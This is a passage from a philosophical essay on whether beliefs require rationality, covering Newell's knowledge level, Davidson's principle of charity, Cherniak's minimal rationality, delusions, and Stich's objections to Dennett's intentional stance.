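Newell argued that levels are real because not everything has them. You can treat any object as a mass and ignore its other properties, but you can't find a logic level in an arbitrary tangle of circuitry. Whether a system has a given level is therefore a fact about the system. Adding a level also requires that engineers be able to build systems to specifications written at that level, which may not be physically possible.

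The argument shows less than Newell wanted. Dennett agrees that some things reward the intentional stance and others don't, which is why he denied that the lectern has beliefs. By 1991 he was also saying that the pattern is objectively there. And the knowledge level is an odd member of Newell's list. He named four features that all the other levels share:

- A description at that level settles what the system will do.
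- The behaviour of the whole comes from each part doing its own job.
- Different behaviour comes from putting parts together differently.
- You can point to the medium, as you can point to the memory cells that hold a symbol.

The knowledge level has none of these four features. Newell called their absence the "surprises" of his theory and said that the knowledge level was still a level, though an unusual one. Someone else could conclude from the same absences that it is a very useful way to describe some systems but not a level in the engineer's sense.

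Hardly anyone took up the question. In a 1993 retrospective, Newell complained that nobody had "even been intrigued" by the proposal that the knowledge level was found, not invented. Young and West later defended him with the American pragmatists' argument that knowledge is real because it has effects, such as the buildings people put up from blueprints. The argument is fair, but it doesn't separate the two positions, because Dennett's "Free Lunch" sign had effects too.

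### Starting from what a rational system would do

If you know what a system has to achieve, you can try to infer how it does it. The neuroscientist David Marr gave this method its best-known form by distinguishing three levels of explanation. At the computational level, you say what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds, and adding suits a shop because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which you unload your basket. At the algorithmic level, you say how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes to add them. At the implementational level, you describe the cogs or chips. Young and West treat Marr's levels as three ways of inquiring into one system, whereas Newell's are supposed to be parts of nature. You could therefore ask all of Marr's questions about any of Newell's levels.

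The psychologist John Anderson turned the idea into a procedure in 1990 and called it rational analysis. You state the goal of some mental process, describe the environment it operates in, and assume as little as you can about the process's limits. Then you derive the best possible behaviour and compare it with what people do. If the two don't match, you revise your assumptions and try again.

Anderson's best-known application was to memory. He and Lael Schooler looked at words in *New York Times* headlines and found that the longer it had been since a word last appeared, the less likely it was to appear that day. The probability fell along much the same curve as human forgetting. If searching memory takes effort, it makes sense to keep recently used facts easy to retrieve and let the others fade. So in Anderson's analysis, forgetting is roughly what a rational system would do, whereas Newell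 had added it to his mixed models as a limit on processing. But this may not show that people are more rational than we thought, because the procedure lets the analyst keep adjusting the assumed goals, environment and effort until the best behaviour matches the data.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, defended much of this method. He argued that what a thing has to do narrows down how it could work. Suppose a ball must enter a box through a hole in a top corner and leave through the opposite corner at the bottom. Even if you can't see inside the box, you know something in it must guide the ball from one hole to the other. Kirsh thought a system's knowledge can constrain its mechanism in a similar way, although he didn't expect each piece of knowledge to match a separate sentence or part inside the system.

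Kirsh objected that the method fails where we would most like to use it. It works when the task is well defined, as in vision or coordinating muscles, because then we can say what a system must know to succeed. In deliberation, nobody can say in advance which facts will be relevant, so nobody can list the knowledge the task requires. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city may have to consider the rent, a sister's illness, a rumour about the company or her own dislike of the sea. Kirsh concluded that the conditions for an informative knowledge-level theory are impossible to satisfy for thinking, problem solving and rational choice.

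This is a serious problem for the method, since folk psychology mostly deals with deliberation, but it is less of a problem for prediction. You can predict that Mrs Gardner's caller will stop for wine without listing everything that might have changed the caller's mind. But you can't derive a design for the caller's brain from that prediction.

Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, describes a more radical objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that knowledge-level theories are too often about fictions. Brooks expected that most intelligent behaviour could come from carefully tuned control systems, added one on top of another, without the designer working out what the machine needed to know. He also thought the machine could succeed without any real concepts of its own. Although he may have been right about how to build robots, Newell defined knowledge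 by what it lets an observer predict, which doesn't require the machine to have concepts. If one of Brooks's robots reliably got round obstacles to reach its charger, an observer could predict its behaviour by assuming that it knew where the charger was, and on Newell's definition that would be enough for knowledge.

### How much Newell conceded

Sloman complained that Newell, like Dennett, built rationality into the idea of having knowledge, when beliefs and desires could simply be parts of an information-processing design. Newell had already granted much of this by the end of his address. He held that a workable model of any real agent must combine the knowledge level with some account of the symbol level. He also wrote that the knowledge level presupposes that knowledge is *about* things, and that the explanation of how symbols come to stand for things lies at the symbol level and below.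 If so, a state gets its content from the agent's design, and rationality comes in later.

Newell's remarks on how programmers talk go further. When a programmer says that a table in a speech program holds the knowledge of how neighbouring sounds affect each other, she means that some process could use the table to choose actions. The process might be far too slow to be useful, and she might not have written it yet. Newell thought that neither problem affected whether the knowledge was there. So a system can have knowledge that it uses badly or never uses, which is very close to Sloman's view.

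Newell kept the link to *possible* rational use. This link makes a difference in the case of a robot that maps every obstacle in a room accurately but drives into them because of a misplaced minus sign in its steering code. An observer who applies Newell's definition to the robot's behaviour will find that one attribution works perfectly, namely that the robot knows where the obstacles are and wants to hit them. An engineer who reads the code will say that the robot is trying to avoid them and has a bug. Newell could reply that the knowledge level is only an approximation and fails in this case. But then the engineer has found out what the robot knows and wants by looking at its design, even though the robot does the opposite of what would be rational.

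## Davidson and the claim that content requires some rationality

The engineer who finds the bug in the robot's steering code assumes that one of the code's data structures is about obstacles. Newell left the question of how a state comes to be about anything to the symbol level. The American philosopher Donald Davidson's answer makes rationality a condition of having beliefs at all, and it is the strongest case for the constitutive claim. His argument starts from a problem about translation.

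### The radical interpreter

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local says "gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". Quine warned that if a translation has people saying startlingly false things, the translator has probably misunderstood the language. Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* how Davidson turned this warning into a condition for interpreting anyone.

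Davidson's "radical interpreter" can't assume that the speaker shares her language, culture or psychology. She can tell from his behaviour which sentences he *holds true*, but that depends on both what the sentences mean and what he believes, and she starts out knowing neither. If he held "gavagai" true and she knew it meant "there's a rabbit", she could conclude that he believed there was a rabbit, and if she knew instead what he believed, she could work out what "gavagai" meant.

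Davidson's way into the circle was to assume that the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true. If he holds "gavagai" true when there are rabbits about and not otherwise, his belief is probably about rabbits. The interpreter can then write:

"Gavagai" is true in his language if and only if there is a rabbit nearby.

A complete theory would yield a line like this for every sentence in the language, working from the meanings of its parts.

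The interpreter also has to assume that the speaker's beliefs fit together and that he acts reasonably on them. Davidson called this the principle of coherence, and the assumption that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true the principle of correspondence. Together they make up the *principle of charity*. Someone deceived by a demon about everything around her could reason perfectly and still be wrong about nearly all of it, so the constitutive claim depends on coherence rather than correspondence.

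### The argument from content

The case for coherence is an argument about what gives a belief its content:

1. A belief's content depends on its relations to other beliefs, and to perception, desire and action.
2. The relations that matter are rational ones. One belief supports another or conflicts with it, or gives the believer a reason to act.
3. So a state with no rational relations to anything has no content.
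4. A belief has to have a content.
5. So a state with no rational relations to anything isn't a belief.

Ludwig's example is the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer. Suppose Anna says there is one and seems sincere, but has no idea what you mean when you ask whether it fires bullets. She might still believe that there is a metal object in the drawer and that people call it a gun. But if she also doesn't expect to find anything when she opens the drawer, or expect the thing to move when someone carries the desk next door, she doesn't seem to believe even that there is an object in there. If, finally, she infers nothing from the sentence, treats no evidence as counting for or against it, and acts the same whether she wants to find a gun or get away from one, then nothing makes her sentence about a gun instead of a stapler or the weather.

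Anna's belief loses its content gradually, which matters for creatures with few beliefs. Davidson thought that a dog couldn't have beliefs at all. If Rover barks up an oak after a cat, nothing he does will settle whether he thinks of it as a cat or as a furry thing with whiskers, or whether he has the many other beliefs that either thought requires. Ludwig replies that we can describe Rover's belief by the whole class of sentences that fit his behaviour equally well. That class excludes many sentences, such as "the cat has turned into an acorn", so Rover can have a belief with rather coarse content.

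The second premise is less obvious than the first, because perhaps irrational relations could give a state its content just as well. Suppose that Anna goes to the fridge whenever she wants something from what she calls "the drawer", and tells visitors that the drawer keeps the milk cold. An interpreter will soon decide that "drawer" is her word for a fridge, and on that reading Anna is perfectly sensible. This is good support for the premise, because it shows that errors start to look like a different meaning when they are systematic enough. But the argument doesn't extend to isolated errors. A chess player who never notices that a knight is about to attack two of his pieces at once still means the same thing by "knight" as other players do, because his other beliefs about knights are enough to fix what he means.

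### Making people right and making them intelligible

If charity meant making a speaker right as often as possible, it would sometimes give the wrong interpretation. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy described a man, Paul, who arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man really drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would say that his belief was about the man he can't see, when Paul clearly has a false belief about the man in front of him.

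Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead. The interpreter should prefer the reading on which the relations among the speaker's beliefs, his desires and the world are as much like her own as possible. Anyone could mistake that glass of water for a martini, so she should expect Paul to make the mistake. Davidson also made allowances for errors that an interpreter could explain, so in practice the two principles often lead to the same interpretation. But an interpreter who follows Grandy assumes only as much rationality as people actually have. If people are generally bad at judging probabilities, she will expect the speaker to be bad at it too.

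In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore criticise a similar idea, that to say what someone believes is to say what state you would be in if you said the same thing. A three-year-old who hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction can correctly suppose that his father has beliefs about it, although the child couldn't have or express those beliefs himself. So what the father can believe doesn't depend on what his interpreter can say. This is a good objection to using Grandy's principle of humanity to *define* belief, but the principle can still be a good way of finding out what people believe.

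### How much rationality?

The argument from content rules out a believer with no rational relations among her states, but Davidson wanted to show something much stronger, that believers are *largely* rational. Ludwig acknowledges this gap. He argues further that as you imagine someone's attitudes becoming more incoherent, you become less sure that you are imagining an agent at all. That is probably true, but it leaves open how much incoherence is too much and how anyone would measure it.

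Cherniak's minimal rationality is much less demanding. He applied it to inferences as well as actions, and it requires an agent to make only some of the useful ones. His example is someone below a dam who doesn't want to drown and supposedly believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If she could never put the two beliefs together, however useful it would be, she could never act on them by running away. Some of the inferences an agent makes must also be worth making. A creature that started with "p" and endlessly deduced "p and p", "p and p and p" and so on would reason without error, but Cherniak denied that it could have beliefs.

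He argued against requiring much more. In his 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, he considered checking a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. The table for *n* logically independent beliefs has 2ⁿ lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for twenty billion years, which was an estimate of the universe's age at the time. It would check roughly 2 × 10⁴¹ lines, too few to finish the table for 138 beliefs, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

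A truth table is the crudest way to check beliefs for consistency, and much better programs often handle thousands of propositions. So the calculation doesn't show that nobody could ever check 138 beliefs. But people have far more beliefs than that, and far less time than the calculation's twenty billion years, so they have to use shortcuts, which miss some inconsistencies.

In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) describes Smith, who lights a match to see whether a gasoline tank is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame, and he isn't suicidal. Cherniak's explanation is that people can think about only a few beliefs at a time and search their memory for the rest by subject. Smith was looking for a source of light, so he didn't recall what he knew about starting fires. Someone who insisted on perfect rationality would have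 to say that Smith briefly stopped believing either that flames ignite gasoline or that his match had a flame. They would have to say the same whenever anyone forgot anything, so people would seem to change their minds constantly.

Cherniak set a higher standard for beliefs that someone is thinking about together. If Jones proved that a = b on one page and that b = c ten pages later, he may still wonder whether a = c. But if he has both results in mind and can't see that a = c, we start to doubt that he understands them. This seems a better requirement than general consistency, because it allows for forgetfulness but still treats some missed inferences as failures to understand.

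Cherniak didn't list the inferences that every believer has to make, and Hoek explains one difficulty with doing so in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*. If you require people to believe the direct consequences of their beliefs, you also require them to believe the direct consequences of those consequences, and enough easy steps can lead to something very hard. Hoek's solution is to count only steps that take no effort. If you believe that tigers and zebras are striped, you already believe that tigers are. But if you believe that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs, you may not believe that it holds 156 eggs, because you may not have done the multiplication.

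Cherniak also imagined people who found our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig doubts that this is possible, because they would need our concepts to make the hard inferences, and having a concept involves seeing the simplest inferences that depend on it. For example, it is difficult to see how someone could have the concept "and" but be unable to infer "tigers are striped" from "tigers and zebras are striped". If Ludwig is right, anyone who has a concept must be able to make a few inferences with it, but that ability still falls well short of being largely rational.

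A person also has no single level of rationality. In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago points out that a logician can prove a complex theorem and then struggle to derive a simple corollary. Jago thinks ideal rationality describes a person's commitments, meaning everything that follows from her judgements. If she rejects one of these consequences, she has made a mistake somewhere, but she may never have believed the consequence.

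### Must a belief be open to evidence?

More recently, Helton (2020) has argued in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that a state counts as a belief only if the person is able to revise it in response to good contrary evidence. The person may rarely do so, but must already have the mental abilities to do it.

Helton's argument has two premises. The first is that if you believe something and have strong enough evidence against it, rationality requires you to revise the belief. The second is that rationality can't require you to revise a state if you lack the psychological abilities to do it, just as it can't require someone who can't read Mandarin to correct her beliefs based on a Mandarin text. It follows that you are able to revise any belief when you have strong enough evidence against it. Helton doesn't count strong feelings as a lack of ability. If only your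 affection for a friend keeps you from accepting that she robbed you, you still believe that she is innocent.

In the difficult case, Sheryl correctly believes that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to give up this one idea, although her other faculties are intact. The market moves to Sundays. She sees the flyers, her friends keep telling her, and she even wanders through the market one Sunday by accident, but she still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays.

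This is hard to accept, because Sheryl says that the market is on Fridays, plans her week accordingly and draws conclusions from it. Helton replies that each of these can happen without belief. People who deceive themselves sincerely say things they don't believe, a child pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student draws conclusions from a supposition she is trying to refute. Helton also describes a girl in a novel who says that her uncle is a vampire, acts on this fantasy and draws conclusions from it, which helps her cope with knowing that he molests her. But the girl has another belief that explains her fantasy, and Sheryl has no such belief.

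The argument from content doesn't help Helton either, because Sheryl's idea still has nearly all the connections that made it about a market and about Fridays. Helton therefore depends on the premise that rationality can't require what a person is unable to do. Yet she also describes a norm as "a measuring tape, not a whip", and we can measure people against a standard they are unable to meet. She would answer that the norms explain when someone deserves rational blame, and that Sheryl doesn't deserve any. Sheryl does seem blameless, but her belief could still be irrational.

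### Is charity only something interpreters need?

Davidson usually asked what a radical interpreter would have to assume, and then drew conclusions about belief itself. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions this method. An interpreter might need an assumption just because she has so little evidence, as a detective may have to assume that a witness is honest even if the witness is lying.

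Davidson answered that language exists for communication, so its meanings have to be publicly available. Ludwig finds this too weak to support the principle of correspondence. It may show that people with similar beliefs and languages can understand each other, but Davidson needed to show that anyone could understand any speaker, in any circumstances. Unlike the radical interpreter, real interpreters also know that other people have much the same bodies and minds as they do and live in similar surroundings. They can use this to work out what someone believes without assuming that believers *must* be mostly right.

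Fodor and Lepore make a similar complaint about prediction, aimed mainly at Dennett. The moon looks larger near the horizon, so you can predict that a friend will see it that way without deciding whether the process behind it is rational. You can also predict that a chess player who always falls for a certain trap will fall for it again. In their view, all you need is a reliable law connecting one mental state to another, or to behaviour. They add that you can predict a newspaper boy's delivery because he intends to make it and people generally do what they intend. This example is weaker, because doing what you intend is a basic part of practical rationality. The other two show that individual predictions can succeed without assuming that the person is rational, but not that *all* the laws about someone's beliefs could be independent of rationality.

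Defenders of charity can reply that a theory without it has changed the subject. *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* raises the possibility that such theories are about a different phenomenon. Fodor and Lepore have a good response. Even if the word "belief" applies only to states that are mostly true or rational, we can imagine "shmeliefs", which do everything that beliefs do and can be true or false, but which could in principle be mostly false. Perhaps we have shmeliefs, and nothing much would change if we did. To rule them out, a defender of charity has to show that a state can't be about anything unless charity holds for it. The argument from content tries to show this, so the defence of charity depends heavily on that argument's first premise.

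### Content from causes

Fodor rejected that premise. In his causal theory, a mental symbol means *cow* because cows cause people to have it. But on a dark night, a horse can also make you mistakenly think "cow", so Fodor had to explain why the symbol doesn't mean *cow or horse in the dark*. He answered that horses cause the thought only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but if horses stopped causing it, cows still would.

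If Fodor was right, a state could be about cows without the help of other beliefs, so Anna's sentence could still be about guns after she lost every related belief. But it might not be a *belief*. You can wonder whether there is a cow in the garden, hope that there is or picture one there, and the content is the same each time. Whether a state is a belief seems to depend on how it interacts with other states, such as whether it leads you to go outside if you want to see a cow. So relations to desire and action still matter, even if they don't fix the content. Whether those relations have to be rational is a separate question, and the causal theory doesn't require most of them to be.

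The theory also works better for "cow" than for "if" or "not", which don't name objects that could cause anything. For words like these, the obvious source of meaning is the inferences people make with them. The argument from content is therefore most convincing for the concepts used in reasoning itself, and less so for concepts of things we can see.

### Delusions

In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti argued that delusions are beliefs and that rationality therefore isn't a condition of belief. People with Capgras delusion, for example, say that an impostor has replaced their spouse. They have poor evidence for this, and they usually keep saying it whatever anyone tells them. Some conclude that they can't really believe it, but Bortolotti replied that ordinary beliefs often have the same faults. People hold on to prejudices and superstitions against the evidence,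 and they act on them inconsistently. If those are beliefs, delusions can't be excluded for being irrational.

Helton's test is instead whether the patient could revise the delusion. The philosopher Carolina Flores argued in 2021 that patients often have this ability, but that strange experiences, motives and biases stop them from using it. If so, a delusion can be very hard to shift and still meet a condition like Helton's.

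Davidson's defenders can accept Bortolotti's examples. As Ludwig argues, we recognise irrationality only against a background of attitudes that make sense. A man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife still knows what a wife is, and that an impostor is someone pretending to be someone else. He may ask where his real wife has gone, or refuse to eat the supposed impostor's cooking. His delusion is about an impostor because of these connections. Some patients show fewer of them and never look for the missing person, so it is less clear what they believe, or whether their delusion is a belief at all.

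Bortolotti has a strong case against the claim that every belief must be rational. Her examples don't refute the weaker claim that a belief needs some rational connections to other states, because the patients she describes have plenty of those. The examples also don't support Davidson's view that a believer must be *largely* rational. A person could have enough of these connections to hold beliefs about wives and impostors and still reason badly about most things.

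## Stich's case against Dennett, and Dennett's replies

Bortolotti's patients are unusual, so a defender of Dennett could treat them as exceptions. In 1981 Stephen Stich made a similar case using mistakes that everybody makes, such as getting a sum wrong. Stich thought much of what Dennett wrote was close to true, but he wanted to remove Dennett's "infatuation with idealized rationality" and his refusal to treat beliefs as inner states.

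### Mistakes an ideal agent couldn't make

On a strict reading of Dennett, an intentional system believes, wants and does exactly what it ought to. It never contradicts itself, and it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. It can't miscalculate, forget or want something that harms it. People do all of these things, and we use the words "believe" and "want" to say so. Stich concluded that if we traded our everyday concepts for Dennett's, we could no longer describe our shortcomings or how we learn to overcome them.

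In Stich's main example, an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down, so he worked out the setting by hand, made a mistake and came to believe the wrong figure. Or perhaps he knew that a nearby asteroid was pulling on the craft but forgot to allow for it. Both explanations make sense, and we might blame him more for one than for the other. But if he believed everything that followed from what he knew, he would have believed the correct setting, and neither explanation could be true.

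Stich gave similar examples for desires. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives. He stares at a bar at the checkout for a minute, then buys it and gobbles it down. Brown dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert, looking for a spider to add to his collection. Stich denied that Brown *ought* to want the spider, without calling him irrational. That denial is enough to challenge the rule that agents have the desires they ought to have. The objection wouldn't apply to expected utility theory, which has no standard for what people ought to want. Dennett can't avoid it as easily, because his rule derives desires from biological needs.

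### The hard line

Stich found two responses to such cases in Dennett's work, sometimes in the same paper. In the one Stich called the *hard line*, Dennett keeps the ideal of rationality and denies that talk of beliefs and desires can describe the lapse. When someone holds irrational beliefs, Dennett had written, "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse".

Stich replied that Dennett's claim that intentional descriptions can't describe irrational agents is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an "intentional description" is by definition a description of an ideally rational agent. But if the term means a description in terms of everyday beliefs and desires, the claim is false, because we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance.

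Stich also denied that we protect the assumption of rationality in the way Dennett thought. When a neighbour's boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. We think much the same about adults who fail the psychologist Peter Wason's reasoning puzzles.

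Dennett's account is more plausible when it is harder to imagine someone making the mistake. Stich illustrated the difference with two employees at a factory. One of them, Oscar, is an engineer who has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. Three years after an explosion, an expert tells a board of inquiry that Oscar's data logically entailed a certain equation, which every competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. But Oscar has an excellent defence, because nobody could have known at the time that the data entailed the equation. The proof depends on a theorem that a Cambridge professor discovered six months after the accident.

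Otto has to memorise a few instructions, one of which is to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He might have been asleep, failed to learn the instructions, or had some sinister motive. He can't excuse himself by saying that he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.

Oscar and Otto both failed to draw a conclusion that followed from their beliefs. A theory that requires logical closure has to treat them alike, but we find Oscar's failure intelligible and Otto's baffling. Stich thought this was because we compare people with ourselves, and any of us would have missed what Oscar missed. He pointed out that Quine, whom Dennett had cited as an ally, was suspicious only of translations that make people *obviously* inconsistent.

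Otto's case gives some support to a weaker version of Dennett's view. If we ruled out every hidden motive and missing belief, we would wonder whether Otto understood the instruction. Cherniak's minimal rationality could explain that reaction without implying that Oscar should have anticipated the theorem.

The hard line would also make psychologists' accounts of reasoning errors incoherent, because they describe these errors in terms of what people believe and infer. Dennett accepted that a chess player can predict that an opponent will forget about a knight after the queen moves. He called such predictions loose generalisations, and thought that anyone who supported them rigorously would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance. But it is hard to see why better evidence would change what the prediction is about. However many games the player had studied, they would still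 be predicting what the opponent will fail to keep in mind.

### Useful beliefs and true ones

Dennett could still defend the hard line if evolution had brought real creatures close to the ideal. As Stich reconstructed the argument, natural selection favours true beliefs, so evolved creatures will have mostly true beliefs and form them in mostly rational ways.

Stich objected that selection favours *useful* beliefs, which may be false. Suppose that an animal falls ill after eating a berry and then avoids every berry that looks similar. If one in twenty of these is poisonous, eating a poisonous one costs the animal 100 units of fitness, and skipping a good one costs 1, then on average:

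- eating a berry costs 0.05 × 100 = 5
- avoiding it costs 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

An animal that believed all the berries were poisonous would be wrong about nineteen in twenty of them and still do very well. It could avoid the berries just as reliably by believing that each of them *might* be poisonous, but selection would not favour this accurate belief over the false one if both led to the same behaviour.

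His other objection was that a method can produce true beliefs without being rational. A child who assumes that bigger coins are worth more will do well in a country that mints its coins that way, but will be wrong about American dimes, which are smaller than nickels. Stich thought social psychologists had found many such methods, which people apply successfully in familiar situations and then extend too far. He developed the objections further in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985).

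Dennett could have avoided both objections by *defining* rational methods as the ones that natural selection favours. Stich warned that you could then no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what a creature ought to believe, and would have to study its body, surroundings and history before you could predict anything. The intentional stance is useful mainly because it lets you make predictions without that study.

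Eslava (2016), in *Intentional Attribution and Rationality*, quotes Dennett as saying that he was careful not to define rationality in terms of what evolution has given us, to avoid a tautology. This keeps his claim about evolved creatures informative but leaves it open to Stich's objections.

Eslava adds an objection from Fodor and Lepore that natural selection can't favour creatures for believing truths unless they really do believe them. Dennett therefore can't appeal to selection while also saying that beliefs exist only in someone's interpretation. This is a problem for his early remarks about beliefs as convenient fictions, but less of one for his position in *Real Patterns*, where the pattern of belief is there whether or not anyone interprets it.

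### The soft line

The *soft line*, as Stich called it, is to accept that the ideal of rationality fits people badly and to weaken it. A theorist could start with an ideally rational agent, remove some of its memory or reasoning ability, and see which imperfect version best predicts the behavior of a given person or species.

Dennett had considered this in 1971. He imagined a set *T* of rules by which an agent moves from some beliefs to others. An ideal agent's set would contain every valid rule, while a real agent's would contain fewer, but always some. His doubts about stopping short of perfection applied here too, since there seemed to be no reason to treat any one set as correct for, say, ten-year-old girls. By 1981 he was more sympathetic and granted that we constantly adjust our predictions using what we have learned about people. He insisted only that we lay this knowledge over "a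 fundamental generative and normative framework".

Stich much preferred the soft line and said it resembled his own view. But he thought the framework underlying it was an illusion, because in most cases we have no idea what an agent ought to believe. Should Descartes have believed his theory of vortices, which explained planetary motion by whirlpools of matter? When a fly goes past, should a frog believe that there is an insect on its right, that there is food there, or only that a flick of the tongue will put something tasty in its mouth? Our intuitions about such questions sometimes come from logic and sometimes from evolution, and the two often conflict.

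These examples make a *general* theory of what agents ought to believe look unlikely, but they don't show that we have no standards at all. We know that Otto should have ordered the evacuation, and a chess player often knows the best move. A collection of local standards might be enough for Dennett's purposes.

Stich also objected to the idea that beliefs needn't correspond to anything in the head. Dennett had admitted that we would be shocked to learn that some "people" were organic puppets, remotely controlled by Martians. But if being a believer only requires being predictable from the intentional stance, the discovery shouldn't matter, because the puppets would be as predictable as before. Stich took our shock as evidence that the everyday concept of belief, at least where moral responsibility is concerned, includes assumptions about what causes behaviour. He called this a hunch and didn't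 claim to have much of an argument for it.

### Belief by resemblance

Stich proposed replacing Dennett's account with a "derationalized" one. On this account, if you say that Maria believes the shop is shut, you mean that she is in an inner state similar to the one that would lead *you* to say sincerely, "The shop is shut." Among other things, the two states must lead to similar inferences. If Maria's inferences are too different from yours, none of your sentences will describe her state well, and you will hesitate to say what she believes.

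This explains why we have no difficulty attributing beliefs to people who make familiar mistakes. The boy at the lemonade stand reasons much as we did at his age, but we can't imagine ourselves failing as Otto does. The account resembles Grandy's principle of humanity, but Grandy was advising interpreters, while Stich was describing what people *mean* when they attribute beliefs.

Stich also used the account to answer an example of Dennett's, in which Jacques shoots Pierre dead in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him on the spot, Tom reads about it in *The Times*, and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but Dennett found it implausible that they share a single inner state. Stich replied that their states only have to be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. He accepted that this makes belief attributions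 vague and dependent on context.

Because Stich took beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour, he accepted that brain scientists might one day discover that there aren't any. Dennett had wanted to protect our status as responsible agents from that kind of discovery.

Stich's account has difficulty with minds that reason better than ours. A Martian who saw every consequence of its beliefs at once would be very unlike us, yet we would find it easier to say what it believed about a chess position than what Otto believed about the red light. Stich could reply that the Martian makes all the inferences we make, plus others. But then failing to make our inferences matters more than making extra ones, and the most obvious explanation is that we care about whether the inferences are good.

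### What does the lemonade seller believe?

In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett replied that no example of familiar irrationality is clear-cut. He agreed that nobody is always rational, but held that when we aren't, our cases "defy description in ordinary terms of belief and desire".

Dennett's reply is most persuasive about the lemonade stand. Suppose that a cup costs 12 cents, and that the boy takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. He has made a mistake, but it's hard to say what he believes. He may not believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, since he might say 13 if you asked him. He may not believe that he has handed over 13 cents either, since perhaps he hasn't counted the coins. Dennett held that there is no precise fact about what the boy believes. To explain why he gave 11 cents, you need to find out how he does subtraction, which means taking the design stance.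 Stich later wrote in a review that, on Dennett's view, the idea that each belief has a single, precise content is "a philosopher's myth".

Dennett is probably right that nothing settles exactly what the boy believes about the sum, but that is a small part of the case, and we can describe the rest as clearly as we usually describe people. The boy believes that he is selling lemonade, that his customer gave him a quarter and that he owes some change, and he wants to give the right amount. These attributions explain why he handed over any coins at all.

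The reply also works less well for the astronaut. If he wrote down the wrong figure, set the controls to it and would have defended it to anyone who asked, he had a definite false belief, reached by a mistake in arithmetic.

Indeterminacy also isn't limited to irrational people, as Dennett's own example of Ella shows. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, called Dennett's case for some indeterminacy "unanswerable" but had no idea how much indeterminacy there was. Stich can accept a good deal of it too, because it is often vague whether two states are similar enough. So the lemonade seller's missing belief doesn't give us a reason to prefer Dennett's account.

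Dennett also answers part of Stich's case by refusing to equate rationality with closure or consistency. He used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, based on shared intuitions. Eslava objects that those intuitions mostly favour consistency, since asking someone to be as rational as possible largely means asking them to be consistent. Eslava also observes that on this view we use ourselves as the standard of rationality.

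That brings Dennett close to Stich, but the two accounts still differ about mistakes that we would make and wouldn't approve of. We can predict these mistakes better by comparing people with ourselves than by asking what we approve of. A tired colleague who knows how easy it is to forget an asteroid might predict that the astronaut will forget it. If she went by what she approves of, she would predict that the astronaut will get the setting right.

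### Doing without the assumption

More than thirty years later, the philosopher Richard Dub asked why Dennett had needed the assumption. In a chapter of Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's collection *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015), Dub found two arguments for it in Dennett's early work, one inherited from Quine and the other from his Oxford supervisor Gilbert Ryle, and rejected both.

The argument from Quine, illustrated by the man under the tree, is that too many interpretations fit what he does unless we assume that he is rational. Dub replied that other assumptions would narrow the choice too. He cited a result Lyle Zynda published in 2000, that whenever someone's preferences fit degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, they also fit degrees of belief that don't.

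The umbrella example shows how this is possible. If you think the chance of rain is 0.6 and the chance of a dry day 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. Now suppose your degrees of belief are instead the squares of these numbers, 0.36 and 0.16, and you weigh each outcome by the square root of your belief in it. Your degrees of belief then add up to only 0.52 instead of 1, but leaving the umbrella is still worth 4, and you will make the same choice in every other case. Your choices alone therefore can't show which description is correct.

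Dub argued that we can choose between interpretations the way scientists choose between theories, by how simple they are and how well they predict. A linguist might find that people accept "p ka q" when they accept p and reject q. If "ka" means "or", they are sensible and she can predict what they will say about other pairs of sentences, but if it means "and" and they are simply irrational, she can't predict anything. She should prefer "or" for that reason, without any special rule about rationality. But if a speaker used "ka" just like "and" except with one difficult sentence, then on the best theory "ka" would mean "and" and the speaker would be making mistakes with that sentence.

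The argument from Ryle concerns the meanings of words. An event counts as a conception only if a pregnancy results, so it would be silly to ask why conceptions cause pregnancies. Dennett thought intentions were similar. If nothing stops you and you raise your arm instead of walking to the door, then you didn't have an intention to leave the room. Dub answered that even if everyday words work like this, scientists often change their meanings. He said that arguing about whether an irrational intention is still an intention is like arguing about whether a wrap is a sandwich.

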